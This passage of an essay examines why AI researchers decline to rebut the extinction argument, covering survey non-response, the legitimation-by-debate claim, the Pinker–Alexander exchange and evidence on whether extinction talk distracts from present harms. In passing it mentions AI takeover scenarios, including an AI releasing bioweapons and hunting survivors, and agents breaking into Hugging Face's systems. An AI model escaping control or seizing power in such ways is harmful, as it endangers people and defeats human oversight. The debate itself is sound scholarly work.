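The last row is hard to believe, because nearly seven in ten worried researchers would have had to answer an email that described the topic only as the future of AI progress. A ratio of 1.5 or 2 is much more plausible, and would mean that most AI researchers put the risk below 5 per cent.

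AI Impacts looked for signs of such a bias in several ways. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them would have given less than 5 per cent, the share giving at least 5 per cent would fall from half to about 42 per cent. The team also used public records to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as invitees overall, so Mitchell was right that senior people answer less often. But those who did respond held much the same views as other respondents. On the question that assumed HLMI, 59 per cent of them gave the worst outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents.

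Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the result was not produced by people already strongly worried about AI, but weaker evidence about sceptics who did not take part, because their views aren't in the data.

Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents to a later survey for their reasons, only twelve replied, and two mentioned consequences they hoped to prevent, such as campaigns to slow AI down. She thinks the share of non-respondents who refused for such reasons is probably below 10 per cent. If it were 10 per cent, and all of them would have answered below 5 per cent while the rest resembled the respondents, the share answering 5 per cent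 or more would be 46 per cent. Twelve replies are very weak evidence, but refusals like Dietterich's would have to be far more common than this to change the result much.

Self-selection can matter more when people know the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question. The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. The later date and the multiple-choice format may explain some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend.

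When a sceptic refuses a survey, it loses a low estimate and the published result becomes slightly more alarming. One answer in 2,778 hardly matters, and Dietterich probably told the public more by explaining his refusal than he would have by answering. But if hundreds of sceptics refused without explaining themselves, the result would shift and readers could not know why. Van Erven answered, regretted it and criticised the questions publicly, so both his estimate and his objection are on record.

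### Asking researchers what worries them

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that AI Impacts should not have asked researchers for forecasts, because doing so treats them as if they had special access to the future and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. In the summer of 2024, the team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, about 3 per cent named existential risk. More named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and job losses (7 per cent).

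This question also assumes that something about AI worries the respondent. Respondents answered in their own words, so they could reject that assumption, and 1.4 per cent did, including one who wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software."

The 3 per cent and AI Impacts' half can both be right, because one survey asked an open question about people's biggest worry and AI Impacts asked how likely they thought extinction was. A researcher might put extinction at 5 per cent but name misinformation as the biggest worry, thinking a flood of it is certain. That person would be in AI Impacts' half and in the other survey's 97 per cent. Someone else might put extinction at 1 per cent and still name it as the biggest worry, because nothing else would be as bad. Consistent with this, 86 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents who were asked said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or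 extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list.

The 3 per cent figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Adding the answers filed under alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment brings the total to at most 10.4 per cent, about the same as for malicious use. The total could be lower because the team could file one answer under up to three headings. But merging other categories raises their totals too, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse.

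O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL had even less protection against non-response. They invited 99,516 people, paid them nothing and got usable responses from about 4 per cent. Depending on how the rest would have answered, the share whose top worry is existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 96 per cent. The team acknowledges that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field.

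Their results support Dietterich on one point, because they show that AI researchers are divided over assumptions like the one he objected to. In the survey, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence (a term left undefined, but which usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks) is inevitable, and 24 per cent disagreed. People who reject such assumptions also tend to worry less about extinction. About 5 per cent of those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not.

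## The Stochastic Parrots authors and the claim that debate gives the argument standing

Margaret Mitchell, who ignored AI Impacts' email, had complained about loaded assumptions earlier in 2023, when an open letter cited her research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the letter that March. The institute wanted all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In the text that appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the organisers ask whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 30,000 people signed, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023).

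The research was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that Mitchell wrote with the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They warned that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text and mislead people with fluent writing. A "stochastic parrot" is their name for a program that strings words together by probability without grasping what they mean. According to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, Gebru complained that the letter's organisers "basically say the opposite of what we say". Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given", much as Dietterich later said of the survey.

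The four authors replied jointly on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published online by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they traced the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They also denied that society's only choice is how fast to build larger systems, in a passage quoted in *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023).

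In their statement, the authors decline to debate extinction itself. They call the powerful digital minds imaginary but do not argue that nobody could build them. However, they do not say that answering the letter would make it more credible. They answered it within days, and the press carried their answer widely. They wrote that they were dismayed at how many computing professionals had signed, but this is a worry about the standing the letter gained from its signatures, not from anyone's reply.

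### Bender's objection to the two camps

In July 2023 Bender published a post titled *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*. Journalists had asked her about a schism between AI ethics researchers, who focus on present harms, and AI safety researchers, who focus on failures of control and catastrophe. She objected that a schism splits something that was once whole, and that these people had never been part of one conversation. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* describes the situation as a "nascent, identity-based conflict". Both descriptions could be accurate, since two groups can be in conflict without ever having been one group.

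In her first reaction to the letter, Bender came closest to the legitimation claim, that answering an argument publicly makes it look more credible than it deserves. According to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, she called the letter a "hot mess", partly because talk of doom helps AI companies by making them seem much more powerful than they are. But in her version the companies benefit rather than the argument, and they benefit whether or not any critic answers the alarm.

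Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed this in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, where they treat predictions of doom and predictions of utopia as two versions of the same hype. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the start. She doesn't discuss extinction there, but someone might take her point as a reason to refuse the question, because it is hard to say whether AI will kill everyone if "AI" names nothing in particular.

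That would be a weak reason, because the first step of the extinction argument can be stated without the word, as the claim that people will build computer systems that plan and act in the world better than humans do. People can dispute this claim, but its meaning is clear. Bender also says that the products sold as AI are separate systems built for separate purposes. This is true of a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and one that recommends films, but much less true of current chatbots. Alexander (2026) points out in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without specific training in those skills.

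Bender has a more substantial reason for doubting the first step. In the slides for a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, she returns to a thought experiment from a 2020 paper about an intelligent octopus that has access only to the form of people's messages. It learns which words tend to follow which, but never what they are about. She thinks language models are in the same position. This is an argument against a premise, so it is at least part of a detailed rebuttal. However, the extinction argument requires systems that act effectively, whether or not they understand anything in a linguist's sense. For example, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company had to remove them regardless of what they understood.

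In the same lecture Bender told humanities scholars that each refusal of AI makes it easier for others to refuse. That resembles the legitimation claim in reverse, since she expects people to be influenced by what others do, but she was talking about using AI products in teaching and research. She also urged her audience to take the initiative in framing the debate. One of her slides is headed "The Great Chatbot Debate", the title of a public event in March 2025 at which she argued with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI about whether chatbots understand language. So her reason for not answering the extinction argument in detail isn't a general objection to public debate.

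### How a reply could lend credibility

The clearest statements of the claim that debate legitimises a view are about subjects other than AI extinction. Elford (2023), in *No Platforming and Academic Freedom*, writes that one of the usual reasons for excluding speakers is that some platforms give obnoxious views "a misplaced credibility". The Philosophers' Magazine's *Justifying Cancel Culture* gives the example of a Covid denier who gains reputation by speaking at a respected university. Pocket reports that people sometimes advise scientists not to debate those who deny established science, for fear of legitimising them.

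By this reasoning, experts who publicly refute the extinction argument could still win it believers. Experts have little time, so the public would assume that they reply only to views worth answering. Many people cannot follow the technical arguments, so they would treat the reply itself as evidence that the view has merit.

The philosopher Neil Levy makes the most careful argument of this kind in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019). He argues that giving someone a platform produces higher-order evidence in favour of their view. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how good other evidence is. For example, the discovery that a lab often mixes up samples is higher-order evidence about its report that a patient is ill. A listener can reasonably think "the university invited her, so she probably knows something", because universities usually have reasons for their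 invitations. The invitation still counts in the speaker's favour even if an opponent refutes every sentence of the speech.

Levy concludes that when there is good reason to think a view is wrong, this evidence is misleading, which is a reason not to create it. But he writes that free speech is valuable and that suppressing it has drawbacks, so this reason is only sometimes strong enough.

The thousands of names on the pause letter show that many people, some of them experts, take seriously the possibility that AI could escape human control, but they aren't evidence about whether it could. Such a list can also mislead, because some of the names were fake. PC Gamer reported that the early list included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, neither of whom had signed, and that the institute then began to verify signatures.

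Levy's argument is about invitations, and a rebuttal differs from an invitation because it also contains reasons against the view. Suppose a listener gives a view a 10 per cent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9, and believes that experts reply four times as often to views that are right as to views that are wrong. If she hears only that an expert has replied, she should multiply the odds by four:

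1/9 × 4 = 4/9

Her estimate goes up to 31 per cent. Now suppose she also reads the reply and finds it convincing, and that a convincing reply is five times as likely when the view is wrong. She then divides by five:

4/9 ÷ 5 = 4/45

Her estimate ends at about 8 per cent, a little lower than where it began.

So the effect of a reply depends on who reads it. With these invented numbers, the audience's average estimate rises if more than about 8 per cent of people hear about the reply but never read it. A reply that makes headlines could easily exceed that share, so the legitimation claim is not silly. But the result depends mostly on the number four, which is that high only when a reply from an expert is surprising.

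### Creationists, Holocaust deniers and AI

The best-known refusals of this kind concern creationism and Holocaust denial. The biologist Richard Dawkins has described asking his colleague Stephen Jay Gould whether to accept an invitation to debate a creationist. Gould told him not to, because creationists benefit from the debate taking place, whoever wins. In *Denying the Holocaust* (1993), the historian Deborah Lipstadt explains that she will not appear alongside deniers because it would give them a legitimacy and stature they do not deserve.

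Gould and Lipstadt both still answered the claims. Gould wrote many essays against creationism and testified against it in an Arkansas court in 1981. Lipstadt wrote a book about the deniers. When one of them, David Irving, sued her for libel, historians working for her defense checked his footnotes against the documents and showed how he had distorted them, and she won in 2000. When a scientist turns down a creationist today, the public loses very little, because many refutations already exist and anyone can look them up.

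Researchers who reject the extinction argument have less to cite. Detailed rebuttals exist, such as those by Thorstad and by Richards and colleagues, but few are in scholarly journals. A researcher could reasonably say "I won't debate this, but I agree with Thorstad's paper". That takes about ten seconds and gives readers an argument to examine. It also meets Levy's condition that there be good reason to think the view is wrong. If the researcher cites no rebuttal, the legitimation claim becomes circular, because people have to accept that the argument is bad before they can accept the reason for not showing them why.

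The other difference is that experts are more divided about AI risk. Hardly any biologists think creationism has a one in ten chance of being true. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024, over half gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond, as with the earlier survey. But even if the true share were only a quarter, AI researchers would still agree far less about this risk than biologists do about evolution.

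The argument also does not need a critic's reply to gain standing. According to Goudarzi (2023), Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement of May 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who changed his mind about the danger, signed it too. After that, hearing that one more professor has written a rebuttal gives the public almost no new information about whether the argument is respectable. In the example above, the multiplier of four might fall to 1.05, and the reply would then do more harm than good only if more than about 95 per cent of the audience missed its contents.

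The claim that debate gives the argument standing still has some merit for particular versions of the argument. If an unknown blogger predicts that AI will kill everyone next March, a reply from a famous laboratory would greatly raise the blogger's profile. Researchers can avoid this by answering Carlsmith or MIRI, who already have readers.

Expert agreement may not be the only thing that matters when deciding whether to give a view a platform. *Not up for debate*, an April 2026 article about universities, describes an issue as settled when evidence and cogent arguments support only one side. It argues that there can be some reason to refuse a platform on an unsettled issue and some reason to offer one on a settled issue. But a refusal based on Levy's argument requires confidence that the view is wrong, and wide disagreement among experts is a reason not to be that confident.

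### Experiments on answering science denial

The legitimation claim includes a prediction about audiences, so psychologists can test something close to it. In 2019 Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six online experiments, five about vaccination and one about climate change, with 1,773 participants in total. Every participant heard or read an interview with someone who denied the science. In the vaccination interview they print, a Mr Miller says nobody should have to accept a vaccine against dysomeria, a fictitious disease, unless the vaccine is 100 per cent safe.

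The psychologists then randomly assigned people to four groups. The first got no reply. The second got a reply with facts about the topic, such as the vaccine's safety record. The third got a reply that exposed the denier's technique, for example by pointing out that no medicine, not even aspirin, is 100 per cent safe. The last group got both kinds of reply. Participants reported their attitude and their intention to be vaccinated (or to act on climate change) before and after.

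The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Having an advocate for science reply improved attitudes by 0.49 standard deviations and intentions by 0.57, compared with no reply. An effect of 0.49 means that roughly 69 per cent of the people who got a reply would have better attitudes than the average person who got none. Replying with facts and exposing the denier's techniques both helped, and combining them gave no clear extra benefit. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replies backfired, even among people who distrusted vaccines or among American conservatives, whom the denier influenced more.

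This is good evidence against the strong form of the legitimation claim, that answering a bad view does more harm than leaving it unanswered. If the reply made the denier look more respectable, its contents more than offset that. But the experiments only compared a denier alone with a denier and an opponent. They did not test the outcome that people who refuse debates often hope for, in which nobody hears the denier. On average, the discussions still left participants with less favourable attitudes than before. Jesse Singal reported for the British Psychological Society that Schmid and Betsch therefore make an exception for cases where an advocate can prevent the debate by staying away.

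Critics of the extinction argument cannot prevent the debate by staying away. The argument's advocates have bestselling books and the attention of governments, so a critic's refusal leaves them unopposed, which was the worst condition in the experiments.

Three laboratory experiments in a later paper, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch's *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020), bear on Levy's claim that argument cannot rebut the evidence a platform creates. The experiments concerned false balance, the impression of an even contest that comes from giving both sides equal room. Adding more advocates for science than deniers did not help, but warning people about false balance beforehand did, whether or not anyone then rebutted the denier. The participants who tested the warning were mainly university students. The results suggest that audiences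 can discount at least some of the credibility a platform confers if someone warns them about false balance. A researcher who worries about legitimising the extinction argument could begin a reply by saying that answering the argument does not mean thinking it likely.

The results apply only partly to a disputed forecast. Schmid and Betsch knew which answer was right and counted a change towards vaccination as a success. In the extinction debate, nobody knows the right answer. If replies move audiences towards whoever is replying, they help a critic who is right but harm the public if the critic is wrong. Replies might also work less well when the other side can cite a Turing Award winner, since the advocate in the experiments spoke for established science. Participants answered straight after the interview, so the effects might have faded by the following week.

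Exposing a technique is also riskier in the AI debate. Demanding a perfectly safe vaccine is a recognised trick because doctors have decades of data on vaccine safety. Asking AI companies for strong evidence that a new system will stay under control may sound similar, but no comparable record exists for systems more capable than people. A critic who calls this request an impossible expectation would have to show that the person making it wants certainty. The pause letter's organisers asked for confidence that effects would be positive and risks manageable, which is demanding but less than proof.

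### Declining the stage and answering in writing

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker is not a machine learning researcher, but his case shows the difference between refusing a debate and refusing to reply, which people often confuse. He has criticised extinction scenarios since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three, challenged him to a public debate "anywhere, anytime".

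Pinker said no six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), where he called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He thinks they reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that their results depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which his side won after Malcolm Gladwell, an opponent, opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. He also saw no sense in betting on an audience vote when people could bet on checkable predictions.

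None of this is the claim that debating an argument gives it standing. Pinker praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity in the magazine Quillette, which would be odd if he wanted to deny Alexander standing. His reason also applies to debates on any subject and doesn't depend on whether AI will kill everyone.

Alexander agreed with Pinker about the format, writing on 6 October that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable and wanted to confront him with it. He still answered Pinker's arguments. One was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more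 intelligent than GPT-3, and that if later models keep improving, they will pass humans at some point. He added that Pinker had doubted such improvement in 2019, 2022 and 2023.

Alexander has the stronger argument about progress, since models did overcome the simple failures that Pinker pointed to. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because a system much cleverer than any chemist might have to wait for the results of a reaction. This matters to any scenario in which AI defeats humanity quickly and in secret.

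Pinker (2026) answered on 23 November with a much longer essay in Quillette, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with a scenario that Alexander helped write, in which an AI releases biological weapons and then hunts the survivors with drones. Four days later, Pinker discussed the subject on Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

Readers lost little from the refusal to debate on stage in this case. Each man quoted the other, so people who followed only one of them still saw some of the other side. Writing also let Alexander look up what Pinker had said years earlier, and gave Pinker seven weeks to respond. Even the experiments by Schmid and Betsch support a written exchange at least as well as a live debate, because participants read the exchange in five of the six experiments and listened to a recording in the other.

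The exchange was heated, but it clarified where the two men disagree. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, notes that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. In her telling, they still disagree about what kind of machine it is.

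## Nature's 2023 editorial and the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Many critics would say that the extinction argument gets too much attention, because AI is already harming people in ways that get too little. This is the distraction claim, that attention to extinction reduces the attention or resources given to those harms. Its best-known statement is *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial Nature published in June 2023.

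Nature's editors wrote that many AI researchers and ethicists they had spoken to were frustrated by doomsday talk. The editors gave two objections to it. First, they argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries race to develop and control it, which attracts investment to tech firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They added that an arms race in AI-powered weapons had already begun and could itself end in catastrophe. Second, they argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves other communities out. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, told Nature that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

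Other researchers said much the same. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had urged people a month earlier to focus on today's problems instead of science fiction. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that the "dramatic idea" of extinction takes attention from things that matter now. In the same interview, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, she briefly explained that she doubted the argument because she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

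For a researcher who agrees with Nature's editors, the distraction claim is a reason to decline, since a detailed rebuttal is also talk about extinction. (Price's argument about who bears the burden of proof was a reply to this editorial.)

### Arguing about priority

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a more limited case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on 30 May 2023, the day the extinction statement came out, on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. They accept that recent progress may have raised the probability that a rogue AI will wipe out humanity. But they argue that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that other AI risks are just as important and much more urgent. They say that a reckless or malicious person with AI's help could probably do any harm a rogue AI might do, and much earlier.

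They also argue that executives who signed should shut down their data centres immediately if they think current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, and that more urgent risks should come first if the signers think the danger depends on some future breakthrough nobody can predict.

None of this is a reason to stay silent about extinction. Lazar and colleagues say extreme risks should be part of the conversation but not dominate it. Their case also depends on how soon the danger might come, which people can debate with evidence. In 2023 they assumed that most signers thought the danger was still some way off. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is hard to reconcile with that assumption. His estimate makes it more pressing to ask why his employer keeps its data centres running, but it also weakens the case for putting off discussion of extinction.

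Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, made a recent version of the distraction claim after Coxon's resignation post, which Fortune reported had more than 150 million views within two days. In *Two dire warnings*, Marcus (2026) found Coxon's account of thinking inside the labs plausible but thought Coxon had said too little about current harms. A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that a decade of warnings had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists invest billions more after each one. He does engage with the extinction argument, though. He objects that even a superintelligent AI that wanted to take over would need some way to kill every last human, and says he has never seen anyone who makes the argument address this with sophistication.

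### Whether extinction talk helps AI companies

Nature's editors and Marcus both make a causal claim about money and power. Swoboda and colleagues examine it by reconstructing the distraction argument from two premises. The first is that extinction talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy discussions, leads companies to frame public debate around future risks, and shifts politicians' proposals towards future AI. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from present harms. They ask whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

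Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is ChatGPT, which both excited investors and alarmed other people. The timing fits, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, months before the open letters. Marcus could strengthen his case by showing that investment jumped after warnings that did not coincide with a new product.

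Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement alongside executives. They add that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates for years while playing risks down. This is a fair point about what causes executives to dominate, but their reply only partly answers Kak, because a list of signatories that includes hundreds of professors can still leave out the people AI has harmed, such as job applicants rejected by a biased program.

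The paper's evidence about how companies frame the debate is thin. In one example, Google's chief executive called the biased output of an image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Any company might do that after an embarrassing failure, whatever it says about the future. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. And one large effect, rather than all four, would be enough to support the distraction claim.

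### When two risks compete for attention

Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, describes two ways extinction warnings might affect AI ethics in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. The total amount of attention to AI's consequences might be fixed, in which case AI ethics loses whatever attention AI safety gains. Or the warnings might interest people in AI's consequences generally, and enough of that interest might extend to AI ethics to leave it better off.

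A little algebra shows how much spillover this takes. Let T be the total attention to AI's risks and s the share that goes to extinction, so that present harms get T × (1 − s). If the share rises to s′, present harms get no less than before only if the total grows to at least

T × (1 − s) / (1 − s′)

For example, if extinction's share rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the total has to grow by half.

Even if attention to present harms grew, it might have grown more without extinction talk. Suppose a parliament spent 90 hours on present harms one year and 100 the next, but would have spent 120 that second year if nobody had mentioned extinction. The talk would have reduced the time spent on present harms by 20 hours, despite the overall increase. Häggström cites a preliminary study by another writer, which suggests that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially in the rest of 2023,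 after the open letters. But he cautions that too much else was changing to draw strong conclusions about the cause. The same caution applies to most of the evidence below, except for the experiments.

### Public concern

If extinction talk distracts the public, people who hear it should become less worried about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

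One group of participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about AI's immediate risks, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

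The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
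| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven results for immediate harm are increases, though only one is statistically clear. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which the distraction claim predicts, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The simple average of those two experiments' results is a drop of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, so a small effect on perceived impact remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a slightly weaker claim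 than their title makes.

In the third experiment, participants also rated immediate risks well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had seen. Häggström reports a similar result from a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics problems.

This is strong evidence against the idea that extinction warnings make ordinary readers forget about bias. However, participants could give both risks a 10, while legislators have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money for grants. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two experiments to rank risks, which is closer to a forced choice, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. The participants had also read just five headlines, whereas people in politics have heard about extinction for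 years.

In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Media coverage

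A trade-off in the media would mean that editors ran fewer stories about present harms because they ran more about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often follows extinction themes. Those headlines show what newspapers printed, but testing for distraction would also require knowing what they left out. An extinction story might have displaced one about biased hiring software or one unrelated to AI.

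Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search data showing that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as extinction became a bigger topic. Searches measure what readers look for, so they are only indirect evidence about what editors choose to publish.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when a message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that extinction campaigns have not produced lasting public action. If they are right, extinction coverage can do harm even if it leaves people's other worries untouched, because each story takes the place of one that might have moved them more. Some of the researchers work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, which gives them a practical interest in which message works, though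 that could be a reason to measure it accurately.

### Research effort

In research, a trade-off would mean fewer papers about present harms, or researchers leaving that subject to work on extinction. The best available data come from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. About 45 per cent matched only safety keywords, 46 per cent matched only ethics keywords, and the rest matched both.

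Roytburg and Miller then measured how often people from the two fields write papers together. In the network of authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. The connections between the fields also depended on very few people, as the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Only 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers' labels were shuffled at random.

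The fields are clearly separate, but less so than the first figure suggests. Just over half of the authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both fields, so many people do some work that touches on both.

The separation between AI safety and AI ethics is weak evidence about whether they compete. Dentists and bridge engineers seldom write papers together, and nobody thinks either field distracts from the other, while two colleagues who share an office may compete for the same grant. If anything, a wide gap suggests that AI safety is not taking many established researchers from AI ethics, though it could still attract students who would otherwise have chosen ethics. Roytburg and Miller mention the distraction argument as one source of the division but do not try to judge it.

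Their yearly totals for the two fields together rose from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so the amount of research was not fixed. Even if every paper in 2020 had been about ethics, the number of ethics papers could have fallen by 2024 only if they made up less than 27 per cent of that year's total. They made up 46 per cent over the whole period, so a fall is very unlikely. Ethics research might still have grown faster without the other field.

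### Funding

Funding would involve a trade-off if donors gave money to work on extinction that they would otherwise have given to work on present harms. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe this as a common complaint among AI ethics researchers, and note that people on the other side sometimes dispute the imbalance. Marcus estimates that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, and possibly more.

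Much of that money came from effective altruists who gave because they were worried about extinction. Without that worry, they might well have funded other causes, such as malaria nets. The traditional supporters of AI ethics kept giving. In August 2023, two months after the editorial, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so figures from 2023 cannot rule out a slower shift away from AI ethics.

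A trade-off is more plausible in government research budgets, because a minister who sets up an institute for AI risk has to decide what it will study. But there is much less evidence about those budgets.

### Law

The distraction claim is most credible when it is about lawmakers' time. Readers can add a worry to the ones they have, but a committee has a limited number of sessions and only a few staff who understand AI. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, says that policymakers need to understand the extinction threat but should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks because resources are limited. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords took a similar view, saying that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, while accepting that nobody could rule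 out a catastrophe.

The clearest example is the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted for governments and companies in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave air pollution to national governments. That is a reasonable defence of the agenda, but with only four roundtables, each one on existential risk left less room for other subjects. By the Paris summit of 2025, the emphasis had moved away from existential risk.

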